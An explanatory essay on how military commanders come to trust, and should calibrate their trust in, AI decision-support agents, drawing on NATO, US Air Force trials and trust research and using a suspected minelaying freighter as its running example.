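# Trust between military commanders and AI decision-support agents in crisis management

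## Crisis command and the software that advises it

A decision-support agent is software that selects, merges and interprets information and proposes options to a human, who decides. Armed forces use such agents in crisis management, which means choosing and carrying out measures to contain a dangerous situation when time is short and information is incomplete. In a crisis, a commander usually cannot check the software's work before acting on it, so the decision to act depends on trust, roughly the expectation that the agent will do what is needed when a mistake would have serious consequences. Misplaced trust can cause accidents even when no enemy is involved. Gilles Desclaux, a retired French general, argued at a NATO meeting in 2021 that an enemy can also deliberately attack the relationship between commander and agent.

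### A ship, a staff and one hour

Commanders have staffs because no commander can absorb everything that bears on a crisis. According to War on the Rocks, an online journal of strategy, each section of a headquarters handles one part of the problem (intelligence, the state of friendly forces, terrain, supply). The section turns its information into a "running estimate", a judgement that it keeps revising and the commander can use. Soldiers call the whole process command and control, or C2.

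A common model of crisis command is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force officer John Boyd devised in the 1970s. In *Cognitive Warfare* (2022), a NATO volume edited by Claverie, Prébot and colleagues, the US Army psychologist Norbou Buchler describes the loop as a time-competitive process, in which the opponent is going through the same loop.

Suppose a naval commander learns that a freighter may be carrying sea mines. The ship will enter the territorial waters of a state that allows no searches in an hour, so the commander must stop it before then or let it pass. Stopping it could mean sending armed sailors aboard an innocent merchant ship, while letting it pass could mean that someone is laying mines in a busy strait by the end of the week. Governments have faced real cases like this, including one over a Chinese ship.

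Observing means collecting radar tracks, satellite pictures, the identity signals that merchant ships broadcast, intercepted calls and port cargo lists. Perhaps two hundred vessels are in the area, and nearly all of this information concerns ships other than the freighter, so the agent's first task is filtering. The staff can tell it in advance what to look for, because staffs already write down the "commander's critical information requirements", the facts that a major decision depends on. For the freighter, one such fact might be whether it stops near a naval arsenal.

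Orienting means making sense of the incoming information. The agent first merges sources, working out whether the radar track, the satellite picture and the broadcast signal belong to the same ship, and then assesses the threat. Suppose the freighter's signal went silent for six hours off an arsenal. The software combines that gap with the ship's ownership and cargo list and estimates the chance of mines at 80 percent. The merging step needs scrutiny because its errors are hard to see afterward. If the six-hour gap belonged to a different ship, the merged track would still show a single named ship, and the 80 percent estimate would rest on that track.

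The agent supports the decision by proposing and comparing courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. The commander could board by helicopter now, send a frigate to shadow the ship, ask for consent from the state whose flag it flies, or let it go. For each option, the agent can list the time and fuel it needs, the forces it ties up and the other side's likely response. The commander picks one or none. The sailors then act, and their first reports come in as new observations. The agent drops options that are no longer possible, such as sending the frigate after forty minutes, when it can no longer get there.

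An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The agent in this example only produces a display, and the freighter sails on unless a person gives an order. War on the Rocks points out that public debate about military AI concentrates on the firing of weapons, while AI is also changing the staff work that happens several steps earlier. The gap between staff work and firing can be short, though. An officer who receives a target and a matching weapon on one screen, with seconds to approve, still makes the decision, but how much thought goes into it depends on what that officer can see and question.

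### Desclaux's chapter and the Anticipe programme

Desclaux came to the subject as a developer of such software. He is a retired lieutenant general of the French Air Force and does research at a laboratory that ENSC, an engineering school for cognitive science in Bordeaux, runs with the defence company Thales. He coordinates the laboratory's "Anticipe" programme, which studies how people and AI can share decisions when commanding air operations.

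On 21 June 2021, ENSC and the Innovation Hub of NATO's Allied Command Transformation held NATO's first scientific meeting on cognitive warfare. Cognitive warfare is hostile action meant to alter how people perceive, reason and decide, including when they work with machines. NATO published the papers in March 2022 in the volume edited by Claverie and colleagues. The fifth chapter, by Desclaux, covers trust between humans and intelligent machines.

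He argues that crises now produce more data than people can grasp, and that machines able to manage a crisis alone are not expected soon, so commanders and software must work as a pair, with trust at the centre. He therefore considers the strength or weakness of that pairing a key security issue and one of the targets of cognitive warfare.

The chapter is a practitioner's argument of about five pages and contains no experiment. Desclaux spends most of it on the first sentence. He states the second in his introduction and returns to it only in passing, when he mentions malware and when he remarks that a system reduced to its operators' limited abilities gives the enemy an advantage.

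Anticipe was more modest than the phrase "intelligent machine" suggests. Desclaux and Prebot, in *Command and Control at the Autonomy and Cognitive Era*, give its full name as Augmented Near real Time Instrument for Critical Information Process Experiment. ENSC, Thales Raytheon Systems and IBM France were developing it within a NATO research group on the human side of AI in command and control, and they hoped to try it in a large NATO exercise at the end of 2019. The team started with the critical information requirements because many simultaneous events can quickly overwhelm the people who must notice which ones matter. One module would track the critical information with IBM's Watson Explorer software. The other, a "cognitive assistant" for the decision itself, was at that stage a simulation built from if-then-else rules that the team drew from doctrine and planning documents.

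For the freighter, such a rule might alert the commander and suggest boarding if the signal is silent for more than four hours and the ship is within fifty miles of the strait. An officer can read that rule and dispute it. Headquarters have since adopted image classifiers and language models, whose outputs do not come with reasons in that form.

Desclaux and Prebot also divided the work of a headquarters into slow planning and a short loop. Slow planning, which turns strategy into tasks, should stay under full human control. The short loop, which merges information about a fleeting target and settles on a response as fast as possible, could have more autonomy as long as it stayed subordinate to the plan, even though this is where a commander has the least time to question the software. The freighter belongs to the short loop.

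### What headquarters use in late 2026

The US military's Maven Smart System, whose main software supplier is Palantir, now covers most of the cycle. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 with a single task in the observation stage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*) that analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and that the first models were meant to alert them when something of interest appeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the present platform takes in more than 150 sources, draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and recommends a weapon for each target. NATO acquired a version in March 2025.

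Use of Maven has grown fast. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Between those dates, Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. In March, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered the department to make Maven a "program of record", with a protected place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September.

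These figures come from officials who are promoting the system, and they measure volume. Neither Stanley's testimony nor the September remarks include how often Maven marked the wrong object or how often an officer overruled it, which one would want to know to judge how far a commander should trust it. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, Stanley has also said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems. One screen is easier to use than ten, but an officer who doubts Maven's output may have fewer separate tools to check it against.

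Agent Network is newer and works closer to the moment of decision. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced its launch in a June 2026 press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The release describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. It states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", which would make it decision support. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists the first uses as military decision-making and "predictive targeting". As a launch announcement, the release promises testing but contains no results.

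ChatGPT Mil is a different sort of tool, meant for office work rather than running a battle. In August 2026 the Department of War added this version of OpenAI's chatbot to GenAI.mil, its portal for general-purpose AI, for "document-heavy unclassified work" such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that one official preferred Google's Gemini, already on the portal, for searching and ChatGPT for text. In the freighter case, ChatGPT Mil could help draft an unclassified request to the flag state, but nobody may paste the secret intercept into it. The portal also offers Grok, so that users can get "a first, second and third opinion", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

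The policy behind these launches is an AI strategy that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network and GenAI.mil, and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and he ties future funding mainly to how much people use a system and how it affects missions.

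Two of these choices bear directly on trust. Usage figures show that officers follow or at least consult the software, but not whether they are right to do so. An officer who has spent months learning where one model tends to go wrong may find it replaced by one with different faults.

### The Air Force trial in Las Vegas

The most striking evidence that such software can plan comes from the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH 3), a US Air Force experiment in September 2025. The host unit, which belongs to Nellis Air Force Base, ran the trial at an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas, according to Henley's Air Force report, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Accounts often place the trial at the base itself.

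Six company teams and one from the host unit brought tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with them. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, investigating an odd electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. The software produced courses of action in under a minute, and the best tool reached 97 percent "viability and tactical validity". Human planners typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

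Other figures are in circulation, and the Air Force caused some of the confusion. Henley also quotes the claim that the machines were "up to 90% faster", but cutting 19 minutes to one saves about 95 percent. The much larger figure of 400 times faster comes from the previous trial, DASH 2. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the quick plans in that trial would not have worked. The Department of War says the software in DASH 2 was on par with people in accuracy. Two vendors there each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. That is far more than any commander can read, so software would have to choose which ones the commander sees.

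Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw DASH 3, gave most of the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, gave them an hour and kept them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot parts of it. Because the real performance data are secret, everyone worked with unclassified approximations. The company behind the 97 percent figure had normalised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages beforehand. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. Ohlund considered none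 of the company tools ready for operational use.

The comparison also sets the best machine against typical people, and Henley gives no viability rate for the other tools. According to War on the Rocks, "viable" means only that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force. Boarding the freighter by helicopter could be viable and still be a disaster if the ship turns out to be carrying harmless cargo such as furniture.

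Even so, the result counts against part of Desclaux's chapter, which says that new problems tend to confuse machines or make them fail, while people get by with approximate answers. In Las Vegas the problems were new to both, and the people did worse than the best tool. However, someone had to tidy that tool's data first, and there may not be time for that in a crisis with only an hour to act.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, was sceptical at first but came to describe some of the machine's outputs as "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation, and reported trusting the system more as a result. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives a score for the plans that officers finished from the machine's drafts, so it is unknown whether the officers found and fixed the flaws in those drafts.

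## What trust in a decision-support agent is

When Lieutenant Nguyen reported after the Las Vegas trial that she trusted the software more, she could have meant that she expected its next plan to be good, that she was willing to risk something by relying on it, or only that she would use it again. Researchers have called all of these trust. They often go together, but they don't have to, and people can easily mistake one for proof of another.

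### Four definitions

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party is willing because it expects the second to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the second. Much later work starts from this definition. A commander who boards the freighter because of the agent's warning is vulnerable in this way, because the warning may be wrong.

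The definition seems to exclude machines. It covers only a party that the trusting person perceives "to act and react with volition", meaning with a will of its own, and the examples given are employees and managers. Willingness can also come from something other than a good opinion of the software. A commander who has a low opinion of it may still be willing to act on its warning when there is no better information.

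In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* adapted the idea to machines. It defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Drawing on social psychology, Lee and See say that beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so in their view the 1995 definition describes the intention that follows trust. Their own definition is vague about whose goals count. An analyst wants an accurate picture, a commander wants to stop the mines, and a government may mostly want to avoid a war.

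Desclaux, in the volume edited by Claverie and colleagues, defines trust as "the degree to which a user believes that a system will behave as expected". This definition mentions neither goals nor stakes. If an agent always marks fishing boats as minelayers, the watch officer can predict its behaviour perfectly but would be foolish to act on it. Mayer and colleagues had already rejected predictability as a definition of trust, using the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Although everyone can predict what that boss will do, nobody takes the risk of bringing the news. Desclaux may have meant "as it is supposed to behave", which is a better definition but requires someone to state what the system is supposed to do.

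In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) start from the traditional view that trust involves believing in both the competence and the goodwill of the other party. They adapt this view to AI by dropping goodwill, so that trust requires "certain expectations about the AI's performance without assuming a particular motive". This avoids having to decide whether software can mean well. They also write that there can be no trust without risk, but their adapted concept does not include risk. This suggests that positive expectations may be enough, in which case an officer could trust an agent whose advice never affects anything.

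The definition of trust should include risk. *Trusting machine intelligence* (2023), by the Norwegian defence researcher Michael Mayer, compares the 1995 and 2004 definitions and treats vulnerability as a significant part of trust, because vulnerability means that getting trust wrong has consequences. Trust can then be defined as the expectation that the agent will do what is needed when mistakes have serious consequences. This definition keeps both Lee and See's view of trust as an attitude and the element of risk.

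Lee and See sort the information that can support such an expectation into performance, process and purpose. In the freighter case, performance is the agent's record, such as how many of its earlier mine warnings proved correct. Process is how it works, for example whether it treats a silent transmitter as suspicious even in waters where transmitters often fail. Purpose is what its designers built it for. Software meant to catch smugglers may be poor at identifying minelayers, however good its record. Lee and See report that trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile.

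### Reliance, confidence and trustworthiness

Reliance is the act of following the agent's advice, and an officer can rely on a system he distrusts. For example, a watch officer with two hundred ship tracks on his screen and two radios going may distrust an agent that has been wrong twice this week. He still accepts its sorting of the tracks because otherwise they would not be sorted at all. Desclaux notes that operators with a high workload tend to rely more on the machine, however much confidence they have in it. Mayer and colleagues describe similar behavior between people, who may cooperate without trust because a manager would punish any betrayal or because they have no alternative.

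An officer may also trust the agent but not use it, because entering the data would take ten minutes and he has four. Lee and See give lack of time and the effort of engaging a system as reasons why trust doesn't lead to reliance. Self-confidence matters too, since an officer who thinks the agent is good but his own judgment is better will decide without it.

Confidence is harder to define because writers use the word differently. Mayer and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in which people have confidence when they do not consider an alternative, as when someone leaves the house each morning without a weapon, and trust when they see the risk and choose to accept it. A captain who has never wondered whether the positions on the electronic chart are right has confidence in the chart. If the same captain, after a week of unreliable satellite navigation, checks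 the radar and decides to go by the chart anyway, the captain trusts it. Balis and O'Neill report another usage, in which confidence is a judgement about a single event and trust is broader.

Software engineers add another meaning, the probability that a program assigns to its own output. The agent's 80 percent for the freighter is one such probability, and it can be wrong. Balis and O'Neill cite a 2021 Defense One report about a US Air Force targeting program whose success rate was supposedly 90 percent but actually closer to 25 percent.

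Trustworthiness is a property of the agent: how far it deserves trust for a given task under given conditions. Colquitt and Rodell, in *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*, also separate trustworthiness from trust in their research on people. They treat trustworthiness as a person's ability, benevolence and integrity, and trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to that person. People can place high trust in a system that is no longer trustworthy. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

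Trust can also change while trustworthiness stays the same. Balis and O'Neill recount a retired French colonel's story about parachute regiments that lost confidence when the army brought in machines to pack their parachutes. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with one of its parachutes, chosen at random, which helped restore the soldiers' confidence. Nothing in the story suggests that the machine packed any better afterwards, and one safe landing is weak evidence that it packed reliably. The soldiers mainly learned that the man who knew the machine best would risk his life on it.

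### The objection that nobody can trust a machine

Some critics think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI at all. On their view, trust involves a belief about the other party's intentions or moral character, and present software has neither. People can therefore rely on it but not trust it, just as they rely on a cable, whose failure is not a betrayal. Balis and O'Neill also cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that nobody needs to trust an AI because people can build it for accountability and hold humans responsible when it fails.

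In a headquarters, it is hard to say only that officers "rely" on an agent and never that they "trust" it. Two officers may both accept the agent's sorting of the tracks, one because he thinks it good and the other because he is swamped. Both rely on the agent, but they will behave quite differently once the pressure drops or a lookout contradicts the screen, and we need a word for that difference. A critic who calls it "expectation of reliability" instead of trust disagrees only about the label.

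People also do not follow the rule. Lee and See review studies in which people responded to computers much as they respond to one another. Dominant users tended to prefer software that told them "You should definitely do this", and submissive ones preferred "Perhaps you should do this". The 1995 definition also depends on whether the trusting person *perceives* a will in the other party, so an officer who wrongly thinks of a fluent chatbot as a colleague with intentions would meet that condition.

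The objection is much stronger about responsibility. No court-martial can try the agent, so a commander who says "I trusted the system" has not passed the blame to anyone. The people around the software also have motives, even though the software has none. Desclaux writes that the machine "is not a partner like any other" because someone programmed it and someone else can reprogram or infect it. Balis and O'Neill accept that users of mature systems will probably be trusting the provider as well as the software. They can therefore safely set motive aside for the program, but not for the supplier, the maintenance team or an intruder. The intruder matters most if the relationship between commander and agent is a target in war.

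A decision-support agent has no motives, but its recommendations reflect priorities that the commander needs to know. Michael Mayer discusses work by Heather Roff and David Danks, who question the habit of treating an autonomous system either as a tool, which only has to be reliable and predictable, or as a moral agent with values of its own. An agent that ranks courses of action fits neither description well. If it ranks the helicopter boarding above the frigate, it has weighed speed against the danger to the sailors, and somebody chose the weights or the data that produced them.

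### Why an average is not enough

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the agent's actual trustworthiness from one situation to the next. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust. Lee and See also want trust to have resolution and specificity, so it is not enough for an officer to trust an agent 75 percent because it is correct 75 percent of the time. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function (merging tracks, say, as opposed to estimating intentions) and to the conditions of the moment.

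For example, suppose the agent is right 90 percent of the time in familiar situations and 60 percent of the time in novel ones, the commander's staff are right 75 percent of the time in both, and half of all situations are novel.

| Whose answer the commander follows | Familiar | Novel | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's, always | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| The staff's, always | 75% | 75% | 75% |
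| The agent's if familiar, the staff's if novel | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| The staff's if familiar, the agent's if novel | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

The agent and the staff both average 75 percent, so a commander who knows only the averages has no reason to prefer either. The gain of 7.5 points comes entirely from knowing when to switch, and a commander who switches at the wrong times loses as much. The pattern in the last row could occur in practice, since officers may well feel most confident on familiar problems and turn to the software when a problem baffles them.

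The commander must also tell novel situations from familiar ones. If he misjudges this in one case out of five, the 82.5 percent falls to 79.5, and if he only guesses, it falls to 75. The same agent's average drops to 66 percent in a crisis where four out of five situations are novel. A test score from exercises therefore predicts performance in a crisis only if the crisis resembles the exercises, and armed forces have few real cases to check this against. Balis and O'Neill point out that contact with adversaries is sporadic, whereas a bank's trading software gets frequent feedback.

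### The cost of being wrong

So far a mistake has been a mistake, whichever way it went. For the freighter, boarding an innocent ship and letting a minelayer pass are different disasters. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, L1 the loss from acting on a false warning and L2 the loss from holding back when the warning is true. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × L1, because it does harm only if the warning is false. Holding back has an expected loss of *p* × L2. Acting is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × L1 is smaller than *p* × L2, which works out as

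*p* > L1 / (L1 + L2).

Suppose the commander judges that boarding an innocent ship would be nine times as bad as letting a minelayer go, perhaps because minesweepers are standing by and the ship's home state has threatened to retaliate. The threshold for boarding is then 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent, which is above the agent's estimate of 80 percent. If letting a minelayer go counts as one unit of loss, boarding has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and letting the ship go has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The commander should therefore let the ship go, even though it is probably carrying mines. If letting a minelayer go were instead nine times as bad as boarding an innocent ship, the threshold would be 10 percent, and the commander should board whenever the estimate exceeded that, even if the ship was probably innocent.

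A commander can therefore believe the agent completely and not act on its warning, or doubt it considerably and still act. In the formula, trust affects *p*, while tolerance for risk depends on L1 and L2, which are judgements about war, law and lives that no one can derive from an accuracy figure. Balis and O'Neill blur this distinction when they write that tolerance for risk is "ultimately an expression of trust".

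Trust matters because *p* should be the commander's own probability, and the agent's estimate is only evidence for it. Suppose the agent estimates 95 percent in unfamiliar waters, which is above the threshold, but its past estimates of 95 percent in such waters were right only 80 percent of the time. The commander should then use 80 percent, which is below the threshold, and hold back. An officer who doesn't know the agent's record cannot make this correction.

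The formula also assumes just two choices. With the frigate still in range, the commander could shadow the ship to gain time, which may be better than either. Nobody knows that one outcome is exactly nine times as bad as another, but the arithmetic still shows how reliable an agent must be. With a ratio of nine to one, being right four times out of five is not enough.

### How researchers measure trust

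Researchers most often measure trust by asking users about it. In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a questionnaire that is still widely used. It came out of a military research programme and was built from words that people associate with trust and distrust. Users rate twelve statements about a system from one to seven. Some statements concern performance, such as whether the system is reliable. Others concern whether it is deceptive, whether it has integrity and whether the user is suspicious of its intent. These cover the motives that Balis and O'Neill set aside, so two studies that both report "trust" may have measured different things.

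Another method is to watch what people do with advice. The researcher asks for an answer, shows the agent's advice and asks again. If an officer first puts the chance of mines at 40 percent, sees the agent's 80 and moves to 60, he has gone half of the way, and the usual formula gives a weight of 0.5:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

For yes-or-no questions, researchers count how often people switch to the agent's answer. In other studies, they record whether a person lets a machine continue or takes over from it. Balis and O'Neill mention a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that is looking for objective ways to measure pilots' trust in AI during dogfights.

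These methods can disagree even when both work properly, because the questionnaire is meant to measure attitude and the change of answer shows behaviour. The swamped watch officer would give the agent a low rating but take nearly all of its advice. An officer whose first answer already matched the agent's 80 percent may trust it a great deal, but the formula can't measure his trust because it would involve dividing by zero. A commander who believes the warning but declines to board looks distrustful to anyone who counts only boardings.

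The timing of a questionnaire also affects which kind of trust it measures. Michael Mayer summarises a 2015 survey by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, who divide trust into a general disposition towards machines, a part that depends on the situation (workload, stress, the risks involved) and a part that people learn from experience with a system. A questionnaire on the first morning probably measures mostly disposition. A changed answer in the tenth hour of an exercise reflects the situation and what the officer has learned by then. An average rating of "the system" also hides the distinction between familiar and novel cases, which made a difference of 7.5 points in the table.

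Neither measure alone can show whether trust is calibrated. A researcher also needs to know whether the agent was right in each case and to compare that with the measure. Desclaux asks for trust to be assessed "on an objective basis, with clear indicators" but doesn't propose any indicators.

### From the analyst to the minister

The discussion so far has treated trust as something between one person and one agent. In a headquarters, the person who decides has often never used the software. An analyst uses it and reports a conclusion to a commander, who then reports their own conclusion to a defence minister or president. Balis and O'Neill argue that military AI needs the trust of operators, commanders, political leaders and the public.

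People lower down can pass trust upward. Balis and O'Neill call this transitive trust and think it explains much of the high confidence in the decision-support systems that British forces use today, because the user groups are small and the users either helped to build the software or know those who did. They expect the effect to fade as systems spread. Michael Mayer reports that Roff and Danks suggest giving each unit a "liaison officer" who works closely with the autonomous system, learns its logic and conveys a well-judged level of trust to the rest. Lee and See add that people also trust roles, as when they trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title. How well second-hand trust works depends partly on whether people can connect someone else's experience with their own situation. This is harder in a novel crisis, where a commander facing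 mines, for example, can infer little from a colleague's praise for the agent's work on smugglers.

Trust also depends on a chain inside the software. Michael Mayer describes trust in operational decision support as resting on trust in the systems below it, starting with the processing of sensor data. Balis and O'Neill list five points at which users need trust: the decision to use AI for the purpose at all, the data, the processing, the output and the wider organisation. They call these multiplicative, so that zero trust at one point makes the whole zero. They offer no scale, so the model should not be used to calculate a trust score. It also describes trustworthiness better than trust, because worthless data make the advice worthless, but a commander who has never thought about the data can still trust the advice completely.

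In the freighter case, the analyst may know that the six-hour gap in the signal could belong to another ship. She tells the commander "80 percent, but I'm not sure of the track". The commander tells the minister that the ship is probably carrying mines, leaving out both the number and the doubt about the track. The minister may also weigh the losses differently. If he thinks a wrongful boarding is only twice as bad as letting the minelayer go, his threshold is 67 percent, and he would board on an estimate that the commander considers too low. The two could spend the rest of the hour arguing about whether to trust the machine, when they actually disagree about how bad a wrongful boarding would be and the minister hasn't heard about the doubt over the track.

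## How trust shapes the joint work of commander and agent

The analyst's doubt about the freighter's track comes from working with the agent all day. Researchers call such a pair a human-autonomy team, meaning people and partly independent software that share a task and adjust to each other. Desclaux, in the volume edited by Claverie and colleagues, traces the term to NASA researchers in 2018 and calls the arrangement a "strange collaboration".

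An officer and an agent are a team only if each adjusts to the other, which doesn't happen between an officer and a calculator. Desclaux writes that when the usual methods fail, the machines query outside databases while the people form informal working groups and look for new experts. With the freighter, the agent might search ownership registers while an officer phones a harbour master, and what each finds should change what the other does next. Trust affects how much checking happens between these steps. An officer who doesn't trust the register search may spend ten minutes of the hour repeating it instead of using the result at once.

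### Why cooperation is hard

Desclaux attributes part of the difficulty to differences in how people and machines reason. Software needs well-defined objectives and priorities, and people are poor at describing theirs. A commander who wants to stop the freighter "without a scene" knows roughly what that means, but an agent that ranks options has to weigh avoiding a scene against other goals, and the commander may never have decided how much it matters. People can improvise and reinterpret a situation as it changes, but their attention, memory and reasoning often fail. Desclaux considers machines particularly reliable in those respects.

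The commander and the agent also have trouble interpreting each other. Users need to understand what the agent does, how and why, well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Desclaux describes two aids: feedback while the system runs, ideally including how far to trust it, and an explanation afterwards. He also wants people to behave in ways the software can interpret, though he admits that untrained users may not accept this easily. If a commander calls off the boarding on a hunch and tells only the helicopter crew, the agent will keep refining the abandoned plan.

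Uncertainty makes both problems worse. Desclaux writes that ambiguous data often overwhelm algorithms, while people understand context and can judge the quality of their own thinking, an ability known as metacognition. A tired officer can tell her commander that a track looks suspicious to her but that she has been awake for twenty hours, and the commander can consider both. In 2021 Desclaux thought that machines lacked this ability "for now".

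### What has changed since 2021

Military headquarters have since begun using language models, programs that learn to produce text by processing vast amounts of it. According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, the Maven system that US forces used against Iran ran on one, Anthropic's Claude. Some of Desclaux's contrasts have held up better than others.

The Las Vegas trial shows that his claim that machines cannot improvise is too strong, at least for planning within a problem someone else has set. Realising that the freighter is a decoy and the mines are on a fishing boat is a different kind of improvisation, and the trial's viability score does not measure it.

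People also no longer have to phrase their requests in a rigid form. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes tests in which commercial speech software recognised 70 to 80 percent of commands to a small robot, but only 5 percent when its vocabulary was much larger than the task required. Today's chatbots accept ordinary sentences on almost any subject, but this can make misunderstandings harder to notice. When software rejects a command, the commander at least knows that something went wrong, whereas an agent that accepts "stop her quietly" may give "quietly" a very different weight than he intended.

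Desclaux is now partly wrong about metacognition. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared the probabilities that language models compute internally with people's confidence in the models' written answers. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the internal probabilities, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models therefore contained useful information about their own reliability that their usual wording did not convey. But the study used multiple-choice and short-answer questions with known answers, so it doesn't show that a model can judge its certainty about what a foreign government will do if sailors board the ship.

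Of Desclaux's contrasts between human and machine, the one that has aged worst credits the machine with reliable memory and reasoning, which describes a database or a rule-based program much better than a language model. Mackiewicz's *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (2026) lists fabricated outputs among the weaknesses of military AI. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional commission in September that small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce substantially different outputs. A commander who expects a rigid but dependable agent may now have a flexible one that sometimes invents things, and would need to check different parts of its work.

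### What the agent can show

Transparency is how well the user can see what the agent is doing and why, what information it is using, and how much uncertainty is involved. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory developed a three-level model of it, which Barnes and colleagues describe.

At the first level, the commander sees what the agent is doing or proposing, such as "board by helicopter now". The second level adds the agent's reasoning, for example that the signal went silent for six hours off an arsenal and that the frigate cannot arrive in time. The third adds what the agent expects to happen, for example that the helicopter will arrive in 35 minutes and that the flag state will protest. The agent can also report its uncertainty at any level. An overall figure of 80 percent would not show that the agent might be nearly sure of the flight time but much less sure that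 the six-hour gap belongs to this ship.

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with a simulated base defence, in which participants directed unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Each participant worked through 24 scenarios, eight with the first level of transparency alone, eight with the first two levels and eight with all three. The agent always recommended a plan A and offered a plan B as an alternative. Incoming alerts supported plan A in 63 percent of scenarios and plan B in the rest, so a participant who always accepted the agent's recommendation would have been wrong more than a third of the time.

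With the reasoning added, participants accepted the agent's preferred plan less often when it was wrong and rejected it less often when it was right. They also rated the system as more trustworthy when they could see the expected outcomes, and the extra information did not slow them down or add to their workload. Barnes and colleagues do not give the size of these effects.

The top level in that experiment included uncertainty, so Stowers and colleagues tested uncertainty separately in a follow-up. Showing it improved decisions, most clearly by helping people reject the agent's plan when the alternative was better. Ratings of trust did not rise significantly, but this would be expected if trust became better calibrated, since it should rise in some scenarios and fall in others. In experiments with a small robot that accompanied infantry, however, showing uncertainty brought no advantage.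 Barnes and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out where and in what format it helps.

Explanations can also mislead. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that an explanation made participants rely more on a language model's answer, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

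These results probably differ from Mercado's because participants in the base defence could check the agent's reasoning against alerts from outside the agent. A language model's explanation comes from the same source as its answer, and a model that is wrong about the freighter can easily produce a fluent reason. "The silence matches earlier minelaying missions" sounds convincing even if it was another ship that went silent. The analyst would learn more from seeing the two track segments that the agent joined, with the time and sensor for each. Length also matters, since in simulated convoy missions that Barnes and colleagues describe, brief reasons reduced misplaced reliance on the agent, and superfluous information made performance worse.

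### Approval and exchange

Desclaux wants the system to do more than give a well-explained recommendation. In his example, it presents several options and rates each one. The operator can then add information that the system lacks, propose his own solutions and have the system evaluate them. Desclaux compares this process to a wargame.

Suppose fifty minutes remain and the agent estimates an 80 percent chance of mines, or odds of four to one. The commander has just learned by phone that a technician repaired the freighter's transmitter during the six silent hours, and he enters this report. The agent treats such a report as three times as likely for an innocent ship as for a minelayer, so it divides the odds by three. The new odds are four to three, a chance of about 57 percent.

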